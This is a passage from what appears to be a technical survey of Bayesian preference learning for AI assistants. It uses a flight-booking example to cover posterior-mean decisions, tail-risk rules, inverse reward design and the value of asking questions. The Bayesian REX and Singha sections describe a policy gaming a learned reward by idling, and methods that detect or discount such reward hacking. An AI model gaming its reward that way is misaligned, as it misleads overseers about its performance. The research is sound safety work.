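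The pooled model cannot represent consistent disagreement between people. As *RewardUQ* explains in an appendix, the standard approach assumes a single fixed reward for each response and attributes all remaining randomness to the act of choosing. When two people consistently want different things, the model therefore treats their disagreement as random error in their choices. The methods that *RewardUQ* compares estimate how well the data determine the pooled reward, so a narrow interval doesn't mean there is little uncertainty about what a particular user wants.

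Some reward models output a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number, which can reflect disagreement between people. Kim and Kim tested one with four user types, and it was right 57.7 percent of the time, about the same as a model that outputs a single reward. Knowing that people differ helps a system predict one person's choices only when it also uses that person's own record to infer their preferences. To do that, it needs a variable for each person and a prior over how people vary, as in the hierarchical models.

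### Language models that update from a conversation

A language model assistant may never fit a reward model to its user. It reads the conversation, including the user's choices so far, and answers. Qiu and colleagues' five-round flight-recommendation task tests whether the model's recommendations change as Bayes' rule requires, using the ideal Bayesian assistant as the benchmark.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The first had no special training. Qiu and colleagues had trained the second on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and the third on the flight the user actually preferred.

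| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on the true choices | No special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant | 84% | 69% | near 33%, as by chance |
| Correlation with the assistant's uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.30 | not reported |
| Error in the belief read from inside the model, after four choices | 0.25 | 0.40 | no sign of the belief |
| The same, after five choices | 0.35 | 0.45 | no sign of the belief |

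The first row measures agreement with the Bayesian assistant, not how often the user got the right flight, so it favours the model trained to imitate that assistant. Still, correct answers taught Bayesian behaviour less well than answers that are sometimes wrong, which seems odd at first.

The example of the invented traveller suggests one reason. Among travellers who have bought the more expensive flight once, 53 percent are better off with it, so a model trained on the true answers would learn to favour it. The Bayesian assistant would always recommend the cheaper flight, because on average the more expensive one costs more than it is worth. The true answers are also noisier training data, because they vary between travellers with the same record, while the assistant's answer depends only on the evidence.

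The second row covers policy entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the three flights. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant was more often uncertain when the assistant was uncertain. Its mistakes were also more sensible, because when it recommended the wrong flight, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the assistant's second choice and 17 percent to the last, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the model trained on the true choices. But both models' raw probabilities were overconfident compared with the assistant's, since each model put more probability on the flight it ranked first than the assistant did.

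Behaviour alone can't show whether a model keeps anything like a posterior. The researchers therefore trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the Bayesian assistant's belief from the language model's internal activity. The last two rows of the table give the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief the probes recovered and the assistant's. In both trained models, the belief became readable from the middle layers onwards, roughly layers 15 to 25 of 42. A similar probe estimated how far the latest choice had shifted the belief, and its estimates correlated with the assistant's actual shift at 0.59 and 0.53.

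A belief that can be read from a model's internal activity doesn't necessarily influence its recommendations, and in these tests more accurate beliefs were not associated with recommendations closer to the Bayesian assistant's. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore altered the internal activity directly. Inserting a particular prior partly changed the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations, and no single layer accounted for the effect. The model trained on the true choices contained more information about the user than it used. When they moved the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into it, its recommendations came closer to the Bayesian assistant's but did not match them.

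Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models on scientific hypotheses, not preferences. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update from evidence in their context, but that step-by-step reasoning and running code bring them close to the exact posterior. This suggests that much of the difficulty is arithmetic. With preferences, someone also has to decide how probable a remark or a click would be under each θ.

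### Three ways to build the assistant

The simplest design is to ask the language model for probabilities, such as the probability that this traveller values an hour at 50 dollars. This needs no training and can take account of anything the traveller has said. But the model may not update its probabilities consistently, and Arcanjo and colleagues found that a language model's stated ranges can be far too narrow. A designer can test for consistency by changing the order of the bookings, which should make no difference, or by mentioning the same booking twice. If the probability of 50 dollars rises at the second mention, the model is double counting.

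A second design gives the arithmetic to a separate program. The language model turns each remark or choice into evidence in an agreed format, and the program multiplies the probabilities and stores the posterior. *QuickLAP* roughly follows this design, and the results with code execution support it. The designer can inspect the posterior and recompute everything if β turns out to be wrong, and the program can skip evidence it has already counted. But the program can represent only the preferences that the designer listed, and it counts the language model's misreadings as real evidence. If the traveller says "I can't face another early start" and the list contains only time and money, the remark is either lost or counted towards the wrong preference.

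The third design, training on a Bayesian teacher, builds the update into the language model, so the assistant can respond without a separate calculation. In the flight task, it also learned something about when to be unsure. But the student learns the teacher's assumptions too. A teacher that assumes β = 0.05 would estimate that the erratic traveller values an hour at 50 dollars when the true value is 60, and the student would learn that mistake. Correcting β later requires retraining the student. The student also only approximates its teacher. After at most five choices by a simulated user, it recommended a different flight from the teacher 16 percent of the time.

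For an assistant that books flights, the separate program seems the best choice, because a few weights cover most of what matters and the calculation takes little compute. The language model can still flag remarks that fit none of those weights, so the designer can extend the list. When a short list isn't enough, as with preferences about writing style, a trained student or an approximate posterior over a network may be the only practical option. The designer would then have to test its confidence against real people's choices.

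## Choosing an action when several preferences remain possible

Even if the flight assistant has estimated its posterior well, it has to choose one ticket while several values of θ are still possible, so it needs a rule that turns a distribution over preferences into a single action.

### When the mean is enough

Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that if a system will learn nothing more and aims for the highest expected value, its best policy is the one that would be optimal if the posterior mean reward were the true reward. In that case, the width of the posterior doesn't affect which policy is best.

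The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits. Each weight is the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits discounted. Let R be the list of rewards and v_π the list of weights for policy π. The weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on what the person wants, so averaging over the posterior affects only R:

$$E[v_\pi \cdot R] = v_\pi \cdot E[R]$$

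The right-hand side is the value of π when the reward function is the posterior mean, so a policy that maximises one side maximises the other. Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of ways to combine losses across starting states, but this argument covers only summing them.

Suppose a flight saves an hour and costs 40 dollars more, and the traveller values an hour at θ dollars. The expected gain from booking it is E[θ] − 40. One assistant is certain that θ is 30, while another gives 10 and 50 a probability of one half each. Both means are 30, so both assistants should book the cheaper flight, even though the second is much less certain of the traveller's preference.

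The system has to average the reward over the possible values of θ, which can give a different result from calculating the reward at the average θ. If θ were the latest arrival time the traveller could accept, and 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. were equally likely, a 7:30 p.m. arrival would have an even chance of being too late. A system that used the mean, 8 p.m., would treat that arrival as acceptable.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, cite work by Choi and Kim that found the single most probable reward function to be a better estimate than the posterior mean. But the theorem is about expected value, and a better estimate of the reward function need not lead to a higher expected value. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*,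 trained programs to play five Atari games using each of these as the reward. The posterior mean led to clearly higher scores in two games (488 against 135 in Enduro, for example), and scores in the other three were too close to show which was better.

### Averages need a common scale

In the flight example, the assistant can average the values of an outcome under different θ because they are all in dollars. Now suppose the traveller is equally likely to want mainly to arrive early or mainly to sleep late. The assistant writes a reward function for each possibility in arbitrary units.

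| | Early flight | Late flight |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to arrive early | 2 | 0 |
| Wants to sleep late | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

The early flight has the higher average. But if the assistant multiplies the second row by three, the averages become 1 for the early flight and 1.5 for the late one. Error-free choices never reveal the scale of a reward function, so the assistant can't tell from them which version of the row is right. The ranking changes because only one row was rescaled. Multiplying both rows by the same positive constant would preserve it.

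The designer therefore has to decide what to hold equal across hypotheses. The table compares the usual choices.

| Convention | What it holds equal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit | The value of a dollar | A dollar may matter more under one hypothesis than another |
| Common β | How often the person errs when options differ by one unit | A careless person counts as having less at stake |
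| Unit-length weights | The length of the list of weights | The answer can change if a feature is in minutes instead of hours |
| Range | The gap between the best and worst options | The answer can change when someone adds an option |
| Variance | The spread of scores across the options | The same, and duplicate options matter too |

Brown and colleagues use unit-length weights. With only two flights and two opposed hypotheses, scaling by range or variance always gives an exact tie, although it seems fairer. Both methods discard the information the assistant needed, which is how strongly the traveller cares. Adding an option that nobody would choose can then break the tie. Suppose a night coach is also available, and it scores −6 if the traveller wants to arrive early and −1 if the traveller wants to sleep late. Scaling by range now gives the early flight an average of 0.75 and the late flight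 0.88. The coach widens the range of scores under the first hypothesis, which shrinks the scaled difference between the flights.

For booking flights, dollars are the best unit, since the traveller pays the premium in dollars. When no common unit exists, the designer can at least compute the decision under several conventions. If the booking depends on the convention, the evidence has not settled which flight to book, even if the posterior looks narrow.

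### Rules that look at the bad cases

An average can also hide the possibility of a bad outcome. After five independent choices of the more expensive flight, the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.002, 0.076 and 0.922 to the traveller valuing that flight at 10, 30 and 50 dollars more than the cheaper one. Paying the 40-dollar premium again would then leave the traveller 30 dollars worse off, 10 dollars worse off or 10 dollars better off than taking the cheaper flight. The expected value is +8.4 dollars.

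A worst-case rule scores each action by its value under the least favourable θ still possible, which is −30 here. A quantile rule ignores a chosen share of the worst cases and scores the action by the worst value that remains. At 5 percent, the score is −10, because the −30 case has a probability of only 0.2 percent. Financial analysts call this score value at risk.

The average over the worst outcomes, called conditional value at risk or CVaR, takes account of everything in the tail. The worst 5 percent consists of the 0.2 percent at −30 and a further 4.8 percent at −10:

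$$\frac{0.002 \times (-30) + 0.048 \times (-10)}{0.05} = -10.8$$

If the cheaper flight counts as zero, the assistant declines to pay the premium under all three rules. The last column shows how many purchases in a row the assistant would have to see, starting from the flat prior, before it would pay the premium.

| Rule | Score after five purchases | Purchases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +8.4 dollars | 2 |
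| 5 percent quantile | −10 dollars | 6 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | −10.8 dollars | 8 |
| Worst case | −30 dollars | No number is enough |

The quantile and the CVaR are close here, but they can differ widely. If the −30 were −3,000, the quantile would still be −10, while the average of the worst 5 percent would fall to about −130. The expected value would still be positive, at about 2.5 dollars.

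The worst case depends on which hypotheses the designer included. A normal distribution over θ has no lowest value, so in practice the system takes the lowest of a set of samples. For a posterior with a standard deviation of 10 dollars, the lowest of 100 samples is typically about 25 dollars below the mean, and the lowest of 10,000 is about 39 dollars below. Drawing more samples to improve accuracy therefore also makes the assistant more cautious.

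### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case planning to a reward function that someone has written down. A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there, so the paper treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer intended rather than a definition of it.

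Let w be the intended weights and w̃ the written ones. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write w̃ if it leads to behaviour that is good according to w, in the environment where the designer tested it:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature totals for the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. The missing constant is hard to compute because it covers every reward the designer might have written, and each requires solving a planning problem. The researchers either estimated it from a sample of alternatives or treated the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

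The test used a grid called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and wrote a reward that achieved this on maps of dirt and grass. The new maps were 5 percent lava, which the reward didn't mention. A robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava. Every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, so the posterior for that weight stayed broad. Planning for the worst case then kept the robot off the lava. The same method helped when two sensors that had always agreed during testing began to disagree. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected instead of to lava that one sensor misidentified as a target.

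These robots had a feature for each type of terrain. In a harder version, the designer forgot that lava might exist and the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method worked about as well when the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target. The inference then relied on behaviour planned from the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so it was harder to find weights that explained the behaviour and to estimate their uncertainty. The literal robot also did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. All of these tests were simulations in which the designers' mistakes followed the assumed model.

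#### What counts as zero

Adding a constant to every option's score under one hypothesis can change which option a worst-case rule chooses, but not which option an expected-value rule chooses. The flight scores above set the cheaper flight at zero under every θ. If the assistant sets the more expensive flight at zero instead, the cheaper one is worth +30, +10 or −10. Its worst case is then −10, so the assistant pays the premium, even though the evidence and the rule have not changed. A worst-case rule chooses the option fixed at zero unless another option is better under every hypothesis, so fixing an option at zero makes it the default.

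Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Fixing the robot's starting state at zero makes it try to stay put when it is very unsure. Fixing the average behaviour from the original environment at zero makes it fall back on what it would have done there. This second reference point performed best, which they attribute to the similarity between the old and new maps. The third is roughly the best total available under each hypothesis, so a plan's score shows how far it falls short of that total. In the flight example, the more expensive flight can fall short by 30 dollars and the cheaper one by only 10, so the assistant takes the cheaper one whichever flight it labels zero. The third reference point seems the soundest choice for a booking with no obvious default.

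The worst case can be found once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a trip has two legs, and the traveller values one at 10 dollars and the other at −10, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. The whole trip is worth zero either way. Taking the worst case for each leg separately gives −20, though no single hypothesis makes both legs bad. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more reliable in *Inverse Reward Design*'s Lavaland experiments. With a limited number of samples, it needs each type of terrain to be penalised in at least one sample, while the whole-route version needs a single sample that penalises all of them. *Inverse Reward Design* didn't settle which version to use, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists the worst case per state, the worst case per trajectory and comparison with a baseline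 as alternatives.

Planning against many reward functions at once takes computation while the robot is moving. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by choosing one cautious reward function before the robot sets out. For each type of terrain, they measure how evenly the posterior spreads over the possible weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the result is above a threshold, they use the lowest possible weight. Otherwise, they use the mean. In three simulated scenarios, their robot crossed less dangerous terrain than robots using related methods, and in two of them it crossed none.

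The threshold makes the behaviour change abruptly. With a threshold of 0.5, the flight assistant would value an hour at 10 dollars after three purchases of the more expensive flight and at 47 dollars after a fourth. Under a CVaR rule, this value would change more gradually.

### Performance bounds and gaming the reward

A designer can also use the posterior to check a policy before running it. In 2020, Brown and colleagues did this with Bayesian REX, a method that learns a posterior over reward functions from ranked demonstrations of a game, without access to the game's score. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward weights, the method estimates the policy's average features once, then computes the policy's value under each sampled reward function with a single multiplication. The 5 percent quantile of those values serves as a lower bound on the policy's performance.

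The researchers included a policy that does nothing, to test whether the lower bound would detect a policy that games the reward. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, an idle player can survive until the emulator times out. The learned reward apparently gave a little credit for each moment of survival, so the idle policy had the highest predicted mean, 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. Its true score was zero, and its lower bound was −1,557, while the ordinary policies all had positive lower bounds.

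In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the bound was misleading. It was 1.0 for the idle policy, which never releases the ball, but −370 for the strongest policy, which had a true score of 401. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained almost no evidence about play that reached the upper layers of bricks. The table shows which policy a designer would have picked in each game.

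| Game | Chosen by | Policy | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Highest predicted mean | Do nothing | 0 |
| Beam Rider | Highest lower bound | Best ordinary policy | 2,587 |
| Breakout | Highest predicted mean | Strongest policy | 401 |
| Breakout | Highest lower bound | Best ordinary policy | 41 |

Choosing by the mean fails completely in one game, and choosing by the bound loses nine tenths of the available score in the other. A wide posterior shows that a policy is unlike the demonstrations, but it doesn't distinguish cheating from unusually good play. The researchers resolved the Breakout case by adding two rankings, one placing a game played by the strongest policy above all the demonstrations and the other placing a game played by the idle policy below them. The strongest policy's bound rose from −370 to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

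They also recorded a person who pretended to play Beam Rider, moving and shooting while trying not to hit anything. This play received a worse bound than both a good attempt and a poor but genuine one. As the paper acknowledges, the bounds hold only if the learned features are adequate, the sampling has worked and the rankings are accurate. If a relevant feature is missing, a bad policy can receive a good bound.

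### Discounting rewards by their uncertainty

A designer can reduce uncertain rewards while a policy is learning, instead of checking the policy once it is finished. The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. If the possible values form a bell curve, this is equivalent to the tail rules, because the 5 percent quantile is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean and the average of the worst 5 percent is 2.06 below. The match is poor for lopsided distributions. For example, after five purchases, the flight assistant's standard deviation is 5.6 dollars, so subtracting 2.06 standard deviations from the mean gives about −3 dollars, while the actual average of the worst 5 percent is −10.8 dollars.

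Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested division instead of subtraction. If μ is the average of five estimates of an action's value, σ_m their standard deviation and σ_h the standard deviation of three annotators' ratings, the score at the settings used in the experiments is

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

The agents moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that appeared to be worth 4 but were harmful. On the largest grid, which had three traps, the method made 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, 93.6 percent fewer than the roughly 4,290 made by a standard learning algorithm. Three established methods for cautious learning, which don't model uncertainty about the reward, did no better than the standard one. On a grid with one trap, measuring uncertainty achieved little unless it affected the decision.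 An ordinary learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode, a version that tracked both kinds of uncertainty but didn't discount by them visited it 13.5 times, and the full method almost never visited it.

The test was easier than it sounds because one of the three simulated annotators was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the experiment's design made the traps uncertain. Real annotators may agree on a wrong reward. When the method used only disagreement among the value estimates, the agent still visited the trap 4 times.

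An agent can avoid traps without completing the task. The full method's true return was −4.0, against −19.8 for the ordinary learner. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 40 steps, an agent that wandered until time ran out would also get −4.0. The paper reports that the agent learned to reach the goal, and the observed return of 9.1 is consistent with that. But it also reports an average gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, while 9.1 and −4.0 are 13.1 apart, so these results need an independent check.

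The formula itself has two problems that subtraction avoids. Singha proves that more uncertainty lowers the score of an action with a positive value, but it raises the score of an action with a negative value. A certain loss of 20 keeps a score of −20, while an expected loss of 30 with a combined uncertainty of 2 gets −10, so the agent would prefer the larger and less certain loss. Division also never turns a positive value negative, so the method can change the ranking of attractive options but can't make an agent fall back on a default worth zero. The flight assistant would score the premium at 8.4/6.6, or about +1.3 dollars, and would pay it however uncertain it was.

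### What caution costs, and when it is worth it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. In the flight example, each refusal of the premium after five purchases costs the traveller 8.4 dollars on average. Ellis and colleagues judge their robot by route length as well as safety, because detours use energy and time. Singha warns that discounting may suppress useful exploration in fields such as scientific discovery.

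Caution also requires a safe default. Taking the cheaper flight is acceptable for most trips, but if the only seat left on the last flight home costs 40 dollars more than usual, declining it leaves the traveller stranded. Similarly, a robot that can sensibly stay put on a lawn would be in danger if it did so on a level crossing. A worst-case rule that compares actions against a badly chosen default, treated as zero, can therefore consistently lead to harm.

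Expected value already counts large losses, which weakens the usual reply that some mistakes can't be undone. If the premium carried a separate 1 percent chance of costing the traveller 1,000 dollars, its expected value would fall below zero and the assistant would refuse it without any special rule. If the traveller particularly dislikes large losses, the reward function should include that dislike.

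Two parts of the reply still hold. First, the probabilities of rare cases are the least trustworthy, since they often come from the prior and not from the person's choices. If the probability of θ = 10 were 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the expected value of an ordinary booking would hardly change, but the expected loss from a catastrophe under θ = 10 would be ten times as large. Second, the posterior-mean theorem assumes no further learning. An assistant that overpays by 30 dollars can learn from the complaint and book differently next month, whereas a robot that drives into lava has no later decisions to improve. A system that counts the value of later corrections therefore has a reason to avoid irreversible actions even if it maximises expected value, and that reason doesn't apply to minor mistakes.

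For ordinary fares, the assistant should go by expected value in dollars. A tail average makes more sense for an expensive, non-refundable booking when an acceptable alternative exists. Neither rule protects against possibilities that the posterior has wrongly excluded. As the erratic traveller example showed, assuming too high a β can lead the assistant to a confident wrong answer. Suppose it estimates the value of an hour at 30 dollars, with a standard deviation of 2, when the true value is 20. The average of the worst 5 percent of its posterior is about 26 dollars, so even under the cautious rule it would pay a 25-dollar premium for an hour worth 20.

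## Deciding whether to ask another question

An assistant that is unsure which flight to book can ask the traveller first. Answering takes the traveller some time, and often no answer would change the booking, so the assistant has to weigh that time against how much an answer is likely to improve its choice.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected gain in decision quality from learning something before acting. Let U(θ, a) be the value of action a to a person with preference parameter θ, and let b be the assistant's current belief. Acting now is worth

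$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

If the assistant asks question q and hears answer y, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b_y, and the assistant can choose its action again. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the standard definition, which goes back to the decision theory of the 1960s:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

After the traveller has bought the more expensive flight once, the probabilities that θ is 10, 30 or 50 dollars are 0.15, 0.32 and 0.53. Paying the 40-dollar premium now has an expected value of −2.56 dollars and declining has an expected value of 0, so without asking, the assistant would decline. If it could learn θ exactly, it would pay only when θ is 50, gaining 10 dollars with a probability of 0.526, so exact knowledge is worth 5.26 dollars. No question about θ can be worth more than that, so a question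 isn't worth asking if the traveller values the effort of answering it at more than 5.26 dollars.

Real answers contain mistakes. Suppose the assistant asks the traveller which of the two flights they would take, and the answer follows the same choice model as a purchase.

| Answer | Probability | Expected value of paying after it | What the assistant books | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dearer flight | 0.476 | +2.58 dollars | The dearer flight | 1.23 dollars |
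| The cheaper flight | 0.524 | −7.23 dollars | The cheaper flight | 0 |

The question is worth 1.23 dollars. All of this value comes from the answer in the first row, because the other answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. At the current mean of 37 dollars an hour, 1.23 dollars equals about two minutes of the traveller's time, which is enough for a quick tap on the screen but not for a questionnaire. If the traveller faced the same choice ten times, exact knowledge would be worth about 53 dollars, and a longer conversation could be worth the time.

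The assistant has to average each action's value over θ before it picks the best action. If it found the best action for each θ and averaged afterwards, it would conclude that every question is worth zero, because it would be assuming that it will know θ when it books.

### Information gain and how it differs

The usual rule for selecting questions looks only at the belief. Expected information gain is the average amount by which the answer reduces the entropy H, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

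$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,H(b_y), \qquad H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. This measure covers the whole belief, while the Fisher information describes what a choice reveals near one value of θ. The table compares this measure with the value of information for questions about paying different premiums to save an hour. The actual booking still costs 40 dollars extra.

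| Premium in the question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars | 0.083 bits | 0.57 dollars |
| 30 dollars | 0.088 bits | 1.01 dollars |
| 40 dollars | 0.084 bits | 1.23 dollars |
| 50 dollars | 0.073 bits | 1.22 dollars |

An assistant that maximises information gain would ask about 30 dollars, though the 40-dollar question is worth more. The 20-dollar question provides almost as much information as the 40-dollar one but has less than half the value. Much of that information distinguishes θ = 10 from θ = 30, which doesn't affect the decision because the assistant declines the premium in both cases.

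The gap widens when θ includes several preferences. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat and would answer without error if asked. Asking gains one bit of information, about 11 times as much as the most informative question in the table. If both flights have only middle seats left, the answer has no value for this booking, but an assistant that chooses questions by information gain would still ask about seats first.

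Information gain needs no list of actions and no common scale for their values, so it suits an assistant building a profile for decisions it can't yet foresee. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) prove for their questioning system that, if answers are independent given θ, picking the most informative question each time gains at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) as much information as the best fixed set of the same number of questions. In their system, a language model proposes what might be unclear in a request and labels answers as likely or unlikely, while a separate program does the Bayesian arithmetic. The system beat all the methods they compared it with on detective cases, puzzles and clinical diagnosis. Tasks like these mostly consist of finding hidden facts, so the difference between information and value matters less than it does in booking flights.

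A designer can also choose questions that help with the decision without computing the full value of information. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a rule called qEUBO, from work by Astudillo and colleagues. The rule shows the person the set of options whose best member has the highest expected value. When answers contain no mistakes, this set also improves the next decision the most. For the traveller, the expected value of the better of the two real flights is 5.26 dollars, which equals the value of an error-free answer.

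### Aiming questions at what demonstrations left open

A learner that chooses questions by information gain asks mostly about preferences it is uncertain of, so it asks too little about those it is more certain of than the evidence justifies. Someone who teaches a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen may keep it well away from the stove but forget to watch how close it comes to people. The demonstrations can then produce a misleading posterior about distance to people, and the robot uses its early questions to correct it. Bıyık and colleagues ran into this problem when they used several poor demonstrations as the prior for comparisons.

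*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) corrects the robot's belief about the person's preferences before the robot asks a question. The system uses the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's interpretation of the task to sort features into those the person attended to, those the person neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps the posterior for the attended features, flattens the belief for the neglected ones and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. As a result, the robot picks pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features when it maximises information gain. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on when answering.

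In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, they compared this with the standard method, which starts from the unrepaired posterior. The score was the true reward of the movements that the learned weights ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, the repaired posterior scored 13.0 percent higher after five questions and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one combination. Starting from the repaired posterior also led to faster learning than aiming questions at the neglected features but leaving the misleading posterior in place.

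Telling the simulated person where to look had mixed effects. With one neglected feature, it helped at first, but scores later declined. Answers that consider only distance to people don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping a coffee cup upright.

Twelve people then answered ten questions per task in each of four conditions. The repaired belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them improved it by more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Because the researchers had told participants what the robot should do and given the robot the correct sorting of features, the study shows that the repair works when the diagnosis is right. In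 the simulations, the robot had to make the diagnosis itself. When it mistook an attended feature for a neglected one, it discarded good evidence and its early scores fell.

The method still chooses questions to maximise information about the weights, so it would ask about distance to people even if every available route kept the same distance from them.

### Assistants that compute the value of asking

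Dong and colleagues apply the value of information to language-model assistants. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, generates closed questions, and predicts how a user with each preference would answer. It then re-estimates the probabilities given each simulated answer. The assistant subtracts a fixed penalty c from each question's value, asks the highest-scoring question if its score is positive, and otherwise acts.

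They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task. The first was to guess an animal from 100 candidates, for a reward of 1. The second was to diagnose one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, for a reward of 10. The third was a flight task adapted from Qiu and colleagues, in which the assistant saw five rounds of a user's choices and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth was online shopping, with details such as size or colour removed from the request.

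The researchers compared the value-of-information method with four alternatives: asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, letting the model decide whether to ask, and never asking. They tuned the fixed number and the threshold separately for each setting, which favours the alternatives. The value-of-information method still matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows Gemini's results on the animal and disease tasks combined, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

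| Cost per question | Value of information | Best rival | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90 percent confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90 percent confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50 percent confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

With correct probabilities, an assistant that asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty for asking should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. The score below zero in the last row therefore suggests that the language model overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and they could check only its top answer, not the whole distribution. They call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone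 still has to set the penalty for a question in the same units as the reward. A fixed penalty is also unrealistic because a tenth question is usually more annoying than the first.

#### Acting first and accepting corrections

Sometimes the easiest way to learn what someone wants is to do something and see whether they object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the comparison between asking and acting. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a small set of written guesses about the user's intent, each weighted by a language model. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions and the corrections the user might make if it acted now. Then it asks or acts, whichever has the higher net value.

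If the traveller can change a booking for free, the assistant can book the cheaper flight and send a confirmation instead of asking. Under the choice model, the traveller objects with probability 0.476, the same probability that they would have named the more expensive flight if asked. The assistant learns as much as it would have by asking, and about half the time the traveller doesn't have to reply. This assumes the traveller reads the confirmation. If the ticket were non-refundable, the assistant would have to ask first.

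REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences on household tasks where the assistant had to learn them. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than always asking. In a question-answering task where users could correct the assistant with little effort, REVOIR often determined that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in these tests, though the assistant used a different model of the user from the one that generated the replies.

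### Recognising that no question is needed

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, test whether language models can tell when missing information doesn't matter. Their rule is to act when at least one action is acceptable under every remaining preference. If Γ(p) is the set of acceptable actions for a complete set of preferences p, the assistant should act whenever

$$\bigcap_{p} \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing$$

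where p runs over all the preferences that fit what the person has revealed. If each possibility has an acceptable action but they share none, the assistant should ask. The same rule covers uncertainty about a group's objective, such as whether to minimise total cost or the largest individual cost. If no action satisfies the person's hard constraints, learning more about preferences can't help, and the assistant should propose the cheapest permitted change, such as a higher budget.

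For the traveller with three possible values of an hour, the same booking is best under all three if the premium is below 10 dollars or above 50. Between those figures, the best booking depends on the value, so the rule requires a question. It would require one even if θ = 50 had a probability of one in a thousand, because it ignores both probabilities and the burden of asking. A shared best action is a sound reason not to ask, since it makes the value of information zero, but the lack of one isn't enough to justify a question.

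The benchmark covers allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people in pairs. Its 4,320 tasks are grouped in twos. Both tasks in a pair have the same kind of missing information or constraint, but the right response to one is to act and to the other is to ask or relax a constraint. Exact solvers determine the right responses. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, made the right decision in 92.6 percent of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6 percent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

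Li and colleagues gave the models half of these tasks under three sets of instructions, and how the instructions described the answer mattered a great deal. A fully correct response also contains a valid action, question or repair.

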